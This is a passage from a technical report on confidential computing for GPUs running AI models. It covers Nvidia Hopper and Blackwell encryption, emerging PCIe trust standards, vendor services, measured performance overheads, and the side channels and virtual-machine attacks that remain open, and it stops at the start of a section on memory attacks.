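A model too large for one GPU must be split across several, which pass activations to each other. In an eight-GPU H100 server, the activations travel through four switches over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs. The first software releases allowed only one confidential GPU per virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, gives one confidential virtual machine all eight GPUs and the switches, and attestation covers both. However, this mode encrypts only the PCIe traffic, because Nvidia removed NVLink encryption from it to improve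 performance. Someone who could tap the links or switches inside the server could therefore read the activations.

Blackwell closes this gap by encrypting NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs in its HGX B200 and B300 servers. Such encryption requires a separate set of keys for each pair of GPUs, since neither can read the other's protected region. Gu and colleagues describe one way to do this with the H100's existing parts. The sender encrypts data into a small unprotected area of its own memory, and the receiver copies it from there and decrypts it. They were writing about the requirements in general, and Nvidia may have built Blackwell's version differently.

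At the CES trade show in January 2026, Nvidia presented its next-generation rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which it describes as a single security domain. According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts every bus among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. This also required a new processor. According to Nvidia's comparison of its own chips, the older Grace processor has no confidential computing, while the new Vera processor supports it. A rack can therefore combine Nvidia's processors and GPUs in one trusted boundary, whereas the H100 depends on a processor from Intel or AMD.

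### Letting the GPU read protected memory directly

Bounce buffers require an extra copy and a round of encryption in software. They also make mistakes more likely, because the driver's developers have to decide whether each kind of data needs protection and may overlook some. Processor makers plan to remove the need for bounce buffers by letting a confidential virtual machine admit a device to its trusted boundary. Intel calls its version TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO.

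Both build on SPDM for authentication and add two more standards. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects PCIe traffic in the link hardware, so software no longer has to encrypt each transfer. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins and leaves the trusted boundary. When the hypervisor assigns a GPU to a virtual machine, a trusted component on the processor contacts its counterpart in the GPU, checks the GPU's identity and firmware, and passes the evidence to the virtual machine. The processor's IOMMU controls which memory a device can reach. If the virtual machine accepts the GPU, the IOMMU lets the GPU read and write private pages. Trusted packets carry a special bit, but the IOMMU still restricts each device to the memory assigned to it.

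Direct access to private memory makes the GPU part of the virtual machine's trusted computing base, so a bug in the GPU's firmware could expose data that the program never sent to it. A bounce buffer limits this risk because the GPU receives only what the driver sends.

The standards are not yet fully in use. Bounce buffers appear to remain the normal method on both Hopper and Blackwell, even though Blackwell was meant to bring direct access. Gu and colleagues cite the release notes for Nvidia's driver version 590, under which both generations still sent all confidential data through bounce buffers. In July 2026 Nvidia tested a Blackwell server with driver 595 and still listed limited bandwidth for encrypted transfers among the causes of slowdown, which fits bounce buffers better than encryption at the full speed of the link. Linux added initial support for encrypted PCIe links and device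 authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026, and its developers planned the rest for later versions.

### Running a model on a customer's own servers

Companies with sensitive data often want to run a model on their own premises, but the model's owner does not want to hand over readable weights. Nvidia publishes a reference design for this case, which uses the same attested key release. The model's owner keeps control of the weights and source code and never sees the prompts or answers. The customer decides which data goes in, where the answers go and what the system may log. In May 2026 Nvidia announced a preview of Google's Gemini 3.0 on Dell servers with confidential Blackwell GPUs. Dell and SpaceXAI offer another proprietary model in a similar way.

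Here the customer is also the possible attacker and has the server in its own building. The argument from packaging therefore matters more than it does in a cloud data center, but it does not apply to every confidential GPU. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* includes an example configuration with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards, whose GDDR7 memory sits in separate chips on the board. If those cards leave their memory in plaintext, as the H100 does, a customer with the right probe could read the weights off the wires. A model owner should find out whether they do before accepting such a card.

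Apple's use is closer to the original cloud case. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles requests that are too demanding for the user's device. Nvidia reports that the service is expanding from Apple's own data centers to Google Cloud, where it uses confidential Blackwell GPUs. There, Apple's users need protection from a host that Apple does not control.

### Confidential Bare Metal

Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026 for model developers who want to rent a whole server without the provider's hypervisor. According to 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Sina, it combines hardware isolation, attestation and access control on dedicated machines, and the developer manages the software stack. It joins two existing options, confidential virtual machines and confidential containers. Removing the hypervisor takes a large piece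 of the provider's software off the machine, but the provider still has physical access to the hardware.

The same announcement extended confidential computing support to Grace Blackwell racks, and Google Cloud is adding it to its A4X Max machines, which use those racks. This is puzzling because Nvidia's comparison lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace. An H100 server relies on its processor to encrypt a virtual machine's memory, but the Grace racks cannot, and the reported description does not explain what replaces that protection. Weights pass through the processor's memory on the way to the GPU, so a developer planning to put valuable weights on such a rack needs to know whether someone with a probe could read them there.

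### Model Vault

Cohere added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September 2026 at no extra charge. Each customer gets a dedicated copy of a Cohere model that runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor with confidential Nvidia GPUs. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can read the prompts or answers. The company plans to adopt Confidential Bare Metal.

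Because Cohere writes the serving software, attestation helps the customer only if someone can examine that software. A matching hash proves that the machine is running the program Cohere registered, but that program could still write prompts to a log. Cohere plans to make the full serving stack open source so that outside auditors can check for this. Until it does, the customer has hardware evidence to guard against the cloud provider but still relies largely on Cohere's assurances about its own software.

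Manoj Govindassamy, who directs inference serving at the company, told Kerner that every request returns an attestation report, but Kerner notes that it is unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts. A single check can be enough if the customer encrypts every prompt to a key that exists only inside the attested virtual machine. Without such a key, a later prompt could go to a different machine that nobody has checked.

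### Other accelerators

Model developers increasingly run the same model on several makes of chip. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* points out that the weights are then only as safe as the least secure chip and data center that hold them. The most prominent alternative to Nvidia's GPUs is Google's TPUs, which it designs for itself and its cloud customers. In November 2025 Google introduced Private AI Compute, which uses TPUs and attestation to process requests from its users' devices in a sealed environment. Google supplies the model, software and hardware, so the service does not show that an outside company could keep its weights secret from Google on a rented TPU. The companies chose Nvidia's GPUs for both Apple's service on Google Cloud and Gemini on Dell's servers.

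## How much speed do confidential GPUs lose?

In published measurements, some workloads run only about 1% slower on confidential GPUs, while some training runs are more than 40 times slower. Much of the difference comes from how often a workload communicates, because confidential mode hardly affects computation. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its usual speed in confidential mode, but received data at only 20% of the usual speed, 11.3 GB per second instead of 55.5.

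The percentages also use different baselines. If a server handles 50% more requests without protection than with it, protection reduces throughput by a third. Several studies report the larger percentage, which is measured against the protected server's throughput.

### One GPU under light and heavy load

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported an overhead below 7% for most queries. With one user at a time, Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 slowed from 132.4 to 123.3 tokens per second, a loss of 6.8%. On the H200, a later Hopper GPU, the loss was 8.8%. The time to first token rose by 18% to 26% for the two smaller models tested, though for the 8B model on the H100 this was only about 5 milliseconds. Phala, which sells confidential computing services, led both this study and Yin and Wang's.

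Zhu and colleagues also found almost no loss on the H100 for a model with 70 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence because the model ran so slowly that a few milliseconds of extra delay would hardly show. It produced only 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 milliseconds. The GPU can read the model's compressed weights, about 35 GB, in about 9 milliseconds, so slow software must have taken up most of the time.

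*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) measured a much larger loss when one H100 switched between three models of seven or eight billion parameters. Only one model was in GPU memory at a time, so the server kept loading weights over the encrypted link. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection, so protection reduced it by 31% to 41%. With a limit of 40 seconds per request, the protected server answered about 50% of requests in time and the unprotected one about 70%. Once a model was in GPU memory, it processed requests equally fast in both modes, so the loss came from loading the models.

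*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, July 2026) found an intermediate loss in ordinary serving, without any swapping of models. On a rented Google Cloud machine, Mistral 7B fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, a loss of 15.0%, and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 994 to 820, a loss of 17.5%. The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower, protected speed.

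Both tests overloaded the server. Mistral received ten requests per second, but the unprotected server completed only 1.54 per second in a separate test with 100 requests in progress. Its users waited 280 seconds for the first token without protection and 341 seconds with it, mostly in a queue. In the separate test, which kept a fixed number of requests in progress, protection reduced throughput by 10% to 17% and lowered the load at which the server reached its limit. Qwen's throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests with protection and at about 40 without it. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was therefore 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without it, a difference that testing the protected server only under a light load would not have predicted.

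A very light load can hide the loss altogether. Yin and Wang's smallest figure for serving, 1.1%, comes from a test in which 1.19 requests arrived per second. If both servers can keep up with that rate, they produce nearly the same number of tokens per second, even if one takes longer on each request.

Faster hardware and software tend to make the relative loss larger, because the delays from protection do not shrink with the rest of the work. The 7% figure from 2024 is therefore a poor guide to current servers. Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300 with the same kind of workload. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, ran an 8B Llama model on an H200 with TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's optimized serving software. The time between tokens rose by 35% to 74%, with the larger increases at small batch sizes. They report a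 throughput gap of 35% to 63% but do not make clear what the percentages are relative to. Judging by the times between tokens, the actual throughput loss was probably between 26% and 39%.

### What each command costs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tried to trace the delays to their causes. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells this technology. They ran each test twice on one server with eight B200 GPUs. They kept the same disks and model files, and changed only the GPU's confidential mode and whether the virtual machine was confidential. They also restarted the server before each run, because an earlier test without a restart had shown a 16% loss for a workload that really lost 2%.

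A kernel submission took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 microseconds with it, which is about 12 microseconds more and 4.6 times as long (the paper's table lists 3.5 times). Waiting for the GPU to finish took no longer than usual. In a confidential machine with all eight GPUs, each submission took about 31 microseconds, so protection adds at least about 12 microseconds.

The delay from protection then has two parts:

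added time per step ≈ (number of submissions × 12 microseconds) + extra time on the encrypted links between GPUs

A single GPU has only the first part. Asad and Grunseid worked through an example with Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, and vLLM, a widely used serving program:

1. The server handled eight requests together, so each decode step produced eight tokens.
2. Without protection it generated 1,772 tokens per second. Each step therefore took 8 ÷ 1,772 seconds, or 4.51 milliseconds.
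3. With protection it generated 1,179 tokens per second, or one step every 6.79 milliseconds.
4. The difference is 2.28 milliseconds. At about 12 microseconds per submission, this corresponds to about 185 submissions per step.

Protection reduced this server's throughput by a third. Encryption used only 0.5% of the processor's time, so a faster cipher would have made little difference. A larger batch would have helped, because each step would have done more work with about the same number of submissions. If a step takes 15 milliseconds, the same 2.28 milliseconds of overhead add only 15%.

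The other way to reduce the delay is to submit work less often. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of kernels that the processor can start with a single command. In a synthetic test that imitated a 36-layer model, Asad and Grunseid submitted 181 kernels one by one at every step. Each step took 2,644 microseconds without protection and 6,358 with it, 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the whole step as one graph, the times were 2,500 and 2,589 microseconds, a difference of less than 4%. Real serving software rarely records a whole step as one graph. In vLLM the graph breaks at every attention layer (the part of the model that draws on earlier tokens), so the example still had about 185 submissions.

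The figure of 12 microseconds is less exact than the example suggests. Asad and Grunseid calculated the figure of 185 by dividing the measured delay by the delay per submission, so the match is only weak evidence for their model. In the synthetic test, the 181 separate submissions added 3,714 microseconds, or more than 20 each.

Yin and Wang also dispute that kernel submissions cause the slowdown. On their B300, submitting kernels separately slowed the protected and unprotected servers equally. They traced a 26% loss to 1,138 small copies to the GPU that each took 1,389 microseconds instead of 32. But when they changed the software to reuse memory for these copies, the server did not get faster. The recorded copy times may have included time spent waiting for other work.

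Other evidence supports the view that confidential computing delays each submission. In *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing in GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025) of the University of Virginia found that kernel launches on real hardware took up to 5.31 times as long with confidential computing on. NVIDIA says that submission delay often slows inference more than reduced bandwidth does. It is still uncertain how much of a particular server's slowdown this delay explains, especially since many servers also lose time in another way.

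### Waiting for the previous token

After each decode step, the GPU sends the new tokens back to the processor. On an ordinary GPU, serving software normally requests this copy and prepares the next step while the copy is in progress. In confidential mode, the request does not return until the transfer is finished, because the processor has to handle the encryption. The software therefore can't start preparing the next step until the copy is done, and the GPU sits idle while it waits for that work.

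Asad and Grunseid measured the effect on a single B200 with SGLang, another serving program. They ran Qwen3-8B with this overlap switched on. Nemotron-3-Super-120B cannot use the overlap because each of its steps depends on the previous one, so losing the overlap could not slow it down.

| Model | Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second, unprotected | Tokens per second, protected | Throughput lost |
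|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 3,828 | 2,513 | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 6,931 | 4,534 | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 16 | 1,195 | 1,161 | 2.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 32 | 1,930 | 1,884 | 2.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 64 | 2,637 | 2,592 | 1.7% |

A larger batch did not help Qwen3-8B. At 64 requests, the GPU was busy 74% of the time without protection and 57% of the time with it.

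The remedy is to have a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the main one, wait for the copy while the main thread prepares the next step. Asad and Grunseid added this change and a few smaller ones to SGLang and tested it with Qwen2.5-72B. With up to 32 simultaneous requests, the protected server's throughput was within 0.6% of the unprotected server's. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%, for prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024.

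Asad and Grunseid present the drop in loss from 35–39% to under 1% as a result for the same workload, but they had switched from an 8-billion-parameter model to a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger model takes longer over each step, so a fixed delay slows it by a smaller percentage. They report elsewhere that the separate thread cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection. This suggests that the fix also works on faster steps, though a full set of results for Qwen3-8B would have been more convincing.

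Yin and Wang tried an even simpler remedy on the B300 by turning off the overlap, which is usually on by default. With the overlap on, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model generated 4,522 tokens per second outside confidential mode and 3,550 in it, a loss of 21%. Turning the overlap off raised the confidential-mode figure to 4,104, which cut the loss to 9%. With the overlap off, a server outside confidential mode generated 4,153, so nearly all of the remaining loss came from giving up the overlap and not from encryption. On an H200, the setting made no real difference in confidential mode.

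Yin and Wang also tried a separate thread. With 512 simultaneous requests, it raised throughput on a B300 from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 without protection. The server therefore reached 92% of the unprotected speed, which closes about half the gap, although Yin and Wang say the change closes up to 92% of it. They had to return the B300 before they could repeat the test, but the same change on an H200 gained 6% to 7%.

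Much of the loss on a single GPU therefore depends on the software. Tinfoil (2026), another vendor, reports a similar range on Blackwell. The time between tokens rose by about 1% with software adapted to confidential mode, by about 30% without it, and by more than 100% when there were few simultaneous requests.

### Encrypted traffic between GPUs

When a model runs on several Blackwell GPUs, encryption also slows the NVLink connections between them. Asad and Grunseid measured this on four B200s. Plain copies lost 11% to 18% of their bandwidth, depending on which part of the GPU did the copying. All-reduce, in which the GPUs add up their partial results and each receives the total, fell 15.7%, from 185 to 156 GB per second. All-to-all, in which every GPU sends different data to every other, fell 12.8%, from 149 to 130 GB per second. The paper rounds both losses to 10%, which is too low. Very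 small writes from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds with encryption, up from 3.7.

The slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs depends on how the model is divided. Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across the GPUs, so each GPU computes only part of a layer's result, and an all-reduce must combine the parts before the GPUs can continue. The amount of data they exchange grows with the number of tokens. Prefill processes thousands of tokens at once, so the GPUs have to wait for the encrypted link. The link matters less during decode, when there is only one new token per request and the GPUs spend most of their time reading memory.

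Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Each GPU holds some complete experts, and a token's data travels only to the GPUs whose experts it needs. Each GPU can also run the attention layers for its own share of the requests, which avoids an all-reduce in those layers.

Asad and Grunseid tested two mixture-of-experts models with answers of 256 tokens. They ran MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs and divided its attention layers between pairs of them. They ran Qwen3.5-397B on eight GPUs without dividing the attention layers. Protection cost the following shares of throughput:

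| Prompt length | MiniMax-M2.7, attention divided | Qwen3.5-397B, attention not divided |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 tokens | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 tokens | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 14.5% | 1.8% |

The loss tends to grow with prompt length under tensor parallelism, because there is more data to add up, but shrinks under expert parallelism, because fixed delays are spread over more computation. For short prompts, the loss was slightly larger with expert parallelism, perhaps because it involves many small messages. The comparison is imperfect because the models and the numbers of GPUs also differ.

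For a more typical task, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048, the loss was smaller. MiniMax-M2.7 with tensor parallelism on eight GPUs lost 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in another, each based on the median of five runs. On four GPUs it lost 1.5%. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so splitting the model across eight required more encryption for very little extra speed.

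These results are for well-configured serving with long answers. When answers were only 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was 14.4%, because the slow prefill took more of the total time. The loss would probably be closer to 14.4% for a service that reads long documents and replies with one word. Single runs also varied by about two percentage points. The same combination of lengths and load showed a loss of 4.8% in one run and 1.1% in another, so small differences between individual results mean little.

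GPUs exchange a lot of data throughout training. On eight B200s, a training step for a dense 41-billion-parameter model, which uses all its weights for every token, took 15.8 seconds in confidential mode instead of 13.95 (13% longer, or 12% less throughput). A step for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size took 2.40 seconds instead of 2.16 (11% longer, or 10% less throughput). Asad and Grunseid summarize the slowdown as 10% to 13%. That range omits a run of the dense model with FP8, a compact number format, in which a step took 18.0 seconds instead of 14.5, or 24% longer. Tinfoil reports that training throughput on Blackwell fell by 18% to 32%, so a slowdown of 10% to 13% is probably at the low end.

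### Why one training study found slowdowns of 40 times

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that data-parallel training on four protected GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average as on unprotected ones, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. In data-parallel training, each GPU has a complete copy of the model and works on different examples. The GPUs then combine their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight, so that all copies stay the same.

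An all-reduce usually passes pieces of the gradients around a ring. With *n* GPUs, the pieces take *n* − 1 steps to add up and another *n* − 1 steps to distribute. At every step, each GPU encrypts the piece it sends and decrypts the piece it receives, so it performs 4 × (*n* − 1) cryptographic operations per all-reduce. The training software starts an all-reduce whenever it has collected a certain amount of gradient data, so that communication overlaps with computation. For GPT-2 XL, this meant 142 all-reduces per training step, so with four GPUs, each GPU performed 142 × 4 × 3 = 1,704 cryptographic operations per step.

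Lee and colleagues wrote their own GPU programs to encrypt and authenticate traffic between GPUs instead of measuring Nvidia's encryption, because no public driver supported confidential training on several GPUs in one virtual machine. They checked these programs against a real confidential H100, and the times for language models agreed to within 1.3% on average. But a single GPU exchanges encrypted data only with the processor, so the check could not test how fast GPUs would encrypt traffic to each other. Blackwell's NVLink encryption reduces bandwidth by only 11% to 18%, and Lee and colleagues' programs were evidently far slower.

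The workload added to the slowdown. Each GPU processed only one example at a time for GPT-2 XL, because larger batches did not fit in memory, so it did little computation relative to the time spent exchanging gradients. The software's default settings also produced many small transfers. When Lee and colleagues collected more gradients before each exchange, the slowdown on four GPUs fell from 41.6 times to 3.03 times, and the slowdown on two GPUs fell to 1.62 times.

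The general point about frequent, small transfers is sound, and Asad and Grunseid's results agree with it. However, the factor of 41.6 comes from an emulation, not a product.

### When weights and caches keep moving

Most of the favorable results assume that the weights and the key-value cache stay in GPU memory. If they do not fit, the server has to keep part of them in the processor's memory and transfer it through a bounce buffer whenever the GPU needs it. Asad and Grunseid found that this path reached about 10 GB per second per GPU and that only one processor core at a time encrypted data for it. Adding threads did not help, and using 16 roughly halved the speed of transfers to the GPU.

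In *PipeLLM*, Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024) served OPT-66B, whose weights take up 132 GB, on an H100 with 80 GB of memory. Protection cut throughput by up to 88.2%. The software moved about 6 GB per second over the bus, compared with about 64 without protection. Fine-tuning the smaller OPT-30B lost 36.2% of its throughput. With few requests, serving OPT-30B, which fits in GPU memory, was about as fast as on an unprotected GPU. As the load grew, the server began moving parts of the key-value cache out of GPU memory and back, and delays grew much faster than without protection.

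PipeLLM reduces the slowdown by encrypting data before the GPU needs it. This works because the order of transfers is usually predictable. For example, a server that goes through a model layer by layer needs the weights of layer 12 after those of layer 11. But to protect against replayed messages, the encryption uses a counter that goes up by one with every transfer. If PipeLLM has encrypted three blocks for the next three counter values and the server then has to send something else first, all three blocks have the wrong values.

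PipeLLM can reorder requests so that the blocks match again, or send small dummy messages to advance the counter to the value a block needs. It encrypts the data again only if neither works. With PipeLLM, the throughput loss stayed below 19.6% for models from 13 to 175 billion parameters, and the serving software needed no changes. This is a large improvement, but the loss can still be large, and a GPU with enough memory avoids it.

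Sending less data also reduces the slowdown. Yin and Wang found that vLLM moved 2.3 GB of cache out of an RTX Pro 6000, though the test later used only a few megabytes of it. When they saved only blocks that the server had already used at least twice, the amount fell to 2.3 MB, and the first token arrived after 544 milliseconds instead of 1,615.

Loading a model is a one-time version of the same problem. GPT-OSS-120B, with 59 GiB of weights, took 287 seconds to load into a confidential B300 with vLLM's default method. Yin and Wang reduced this to 8.4 seconds by opening eight sessions between the program and the GPU and sending the weights through them in parallel, because threads within one session cannot use the encrypted path at the same time. An existing fast loader had already cut the time to 36 seconds, so not all of the improvement has to do with encryption. Load time still matters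 for a service that starts new servers when demand rises. Attestation adds little to startup time. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for the processor and GPU together, with the verifier on the same machine.

The most extreme slowdown occurs with unified memory, which lets a GPU program use the CPU's memory as if it were its own. When the program accesses data that is not on the GPU, it waits while the system moves the data there, and in confidential mode the system must also encrypt the data. Yang and colleagues found that a kernel could take up to 164,030 times as long this way. Yang and Jog (2026) work on reducing this slowdown in *LÆGIS*. A language model server normally doesn't need to use unified memory this way, but an older scientific program might.

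Confidential mode also slows data transfers between servers. Network cards can normally read and write GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data goes through both servers' processors. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second for confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB per second without protection. The lower speed makes it hard to spread a very large model over several servers, or to use one group of servers for prefill and another for decode.

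### Nvidia's figure of 98%

Nvidia advertises that confidential computing delivers 98% of normal performance, based on a test of Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests and two prompt lengths. The throughput losses in Nvidia's table range from 1.0% to 7.5% and average 3.9% over the 14 combinations of request count and prompt length. Only two combinations reach at least 98% of normal throughput. For prompts of 1,024 tokens, the loss was 2.0% with 4 requests and 7.5% with 128. Elsewhere in the same article, Nvidia writes "up to 98%", which is more accurate. Nvidia also measured time to first token, the metric that rose most in several other studies, but left it out of the table.

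The test used SGLang modified for confidential mode, including CUDA graphs for prefill and a separate thread for copies. An unmodified version of another serving program may lose several times as much speed.

Although Nvidia, Confidential.ai, Phala and Tinfoil all sell confidential computing and benefit if it looks fast, that alone does not discredit their measurements. Asad and Grunseid published the raw numbers that show where their summary is too favorable, and both they and Tinfoil report large losses for unmodified software. But the vendors chose the models, prompt and answer lengths, and configurations behind their headline results. The researchers at Mozilla measured a loss of 15% to 17.5% on a rented machine and reported no special tuning. They used an older GPU, so their result does not contradict Nvidia's results for Blackwell.

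### Running the model on the processor alone

A small model can also run inside a processor's TEE, without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 on Intel server processors, in a study for which Intel provided hardware and funding. On a single processor, SGX added 5% to 6% overhead compared with running directly on the hardware. TDX added 6% to 11%, including 2% to 5% from the virtual machine itself. These overheads are similar to the 4% to 8% the study found for a confidential H100, although the processor, unlike the H100, encrypts its external memory.

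Using two processors in one server raised the TDX overhead to between 12% and 24%, partly because the link between the processors is encrypted and partly because TDX did not follow instructions about which processor's memory to use. With SGX, the overhead reached 230%. The slowdown affects larger models most. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not fit into one processor's memory, and on two it took more than 200 milliseconds per token, which is slower than most people read.

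The GPU was much faster in absolute terms but cost more to rent. Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of generating a million tokens with Llama 2 7B, using prompts and answers of 128 tokens each and Google's discounted spot prices for the processors. For single requests, the confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a processor with TDX. The processor's cost advantage shrank as the batch grew and disappeared at a batch size of 128. Longer prompts also reduced it, because they involve more arithmetic, which GPUs do far faster.

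The result depends on rental prices, which change, and on a small model that leaves an H100 mostly idle. It still shows that a hospital with a few short queries an hour may not need a confidential GPU, although a busy chat service almost certainly does.

### Memory, energy and rent

Confidential mode takes up very little GPU memory. On a B200, the driver reserves an extra 700 MB, about 0.4% of the usable 183 GB, and this amount does not grow with the size of the model. For Llama 2 7B, 700 MB would hold the key-value cache for about 1,400 tokens.

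Asad and Grunseid say that energy use is unaffected or even lower. Their measurements support this for power but not for energy per token. When Qwen3-8B lost its overlap, the GPU's power fell from 687 to 543 watts because it was idle more often. Its output fell proportionally more, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. Dividing power by output gives 0.062 joules per token without protection and 0.080 with it, an increase of 29%. For Nemotron, which had no overlap, the energy per token was almost the same in both modes. Unsuitable software therefore increases the energy per token as well as reducing speed. The increase for the whole server could differ, since its processors, memory and fans also use power while the GPU waits.

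If the hourly rent stays the same, a server that loses 3% of its throughput makes each token about 3% more expensive. A 17.5% loss, as in the Mozilla study of Qwen3, raises the price per token by 21%, and a 38.9% loss raises it by 64%. Wang and colleagues recommend planning for 15% to 25% more capacity on a single H100 and then testing with the actual workload. For a company that already pays for dozens of GPUs, spending a few weeks adapting the serving software could save more than any hardware discount.

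## Which attacks does a confidential GPU leave open?

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), lists software attacks, "basic physical attacks", replayed data and rollbacks to older software among the threats that confidential mode is meant to stop. It excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks. A provider can therefore cut the power or the network at any time, but it gains no data by doing so, because the session keys disappear when the GPU resets.

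The main physical attack that Nvidia excludes from its threat model is opening the GPU's package. Many side channels also remain. The GPU turns off its performance counters, disables its debugging port, and gives the motherboard's remote-management chip only basic health data, but these precautions don't hide its power draw or electromagnetic emissions. Wang and Oswald note that GPUs tend to emit stronger signals than CPUs because they use more power and move more data.

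### Taking over the confidential virtual machine

The GPU accepts commands from whoever holds the session keys, and the driver inside the confidential virtual machine holds them. An attacker who breaks into that virtual machine can read the weights and prompts before they reach the GPU, decrypt everything in the bounce buffers, or order the GPU to send back the contents of its protected memory encrypted with a key the attacker already has. The GPU's firewall, encryption and attestation would not stop any of this, even though they would all be working as designed.

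Every serious flaw in TDX or SEV-SNP is therefore a potential flaw in the confidential GPU, and researchers keep finding them. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp (2023), which it calls the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection, and HyperTheft (2024), which extracted model weights by observing ciphertext. In February 2025, Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD processors checked signatures on microcode, the updatable code inside the processor. An attacker could use this weakness to load malicious microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP.

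### What the host can see on the bus

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, an early version of the IBM and Ohio State study, identified six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. They published a revised analysis in 2026. Nvidia's software encrypts the contents of most messages but leaves some of the bookkeeping around them exposed:

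| Data path | What a hostile host can see or change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GPU System Processor | Message counts and queue positions | Identify some commands; repeat, reorder or drop them |
| The driver's own memory transfers | How long each transfer takes | Estimate its size |
| Reports of GPU memory faults | A pointer that moves with each new fault | Count the faults, which are rare |
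| Unified-memory operations | Queue pointers and completion signals used during setup | Disrupt the setup, but not alter the signed commands |
| Memory erasure | The erase commands and their completion signals | Observe erasures and alter the signals |
| CUDA programs | Unknown, because the driver is closed | Unknown |

The first path is the most exposed. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command. If a command takes up more than one place in the queue, a host can identify its type with high accuracy from the number of places alone. The host could also change the queue positions, which would affect which commands the GPU carries out and in what order, but it could not rewrite their contents.

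The timing leak is coarser. The researchers recorded 4,394 of the driver's own transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, but size made little difference among the small ones.

None of these findings gave the researchers any weights or prompts, but they weaken the claim that the host learns nothing and cannot interfere. The 2025 version treated tampering with the setup queue for unified memory as only denial of service, whereas the 2026 version counts it as a partial loss of integrity. The largest uncertainty is the protection of the CUDA path, which the researchers could not check. That path carries the weights, the prompts and the commands that run the model.

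The researchers reported the findings to Nvidia's product security team but don't mention a reply in their papers. They recommend encrypting the bookkeeping data as well, and making commands take a constant time or adding random delays. Newer drivers have separate keys for memory erasure, including an encryption key that is still unused. The researchers speculate that Nvidia may eventually use it to hide the erase commands. Letting the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly should also help, since the exposed queues would no longer need to be in unprotected memory.

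### What size and timing reveal

Even perfect encryption would leave each message's length visible, because AES-GCM ciphertext is as long as the plaintext, plus a short tag. The doctor's prompt of 1,024 tokens crosses the bus as about 4 KB of ciphertext, and a prompt of 50 tokens as about 200 bytes. If the server handles one request at a time, the GPU returns a small encrypted message after each decode step, so the provider can count the tokens in the answer. If a hospital's model replied "not urgent" to most cases and wrote a paragraph about the rest, the provider could tell which patients were urgent without decrypting anything.

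Padding every transfer to the same size would hide the byte counts with little overhead, but the GPU would still take longer to process a longer prompt, which could reveal the prompt's length. The server would also have to generate dummy tokens to hide the length of answers, and these take as much GPU time as real ones. Batching helps somewhat, because each step serves many users. *Telekine*, by Hunt and colleagues, had already shown that an attacker can exploit the timing of GPU commands.

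### Four attacks on server memory

Between December 2024 and October 2025, two groups of academic researchers published four attacks on the memory modules that hold a confidential virtual machine's encrypted data.

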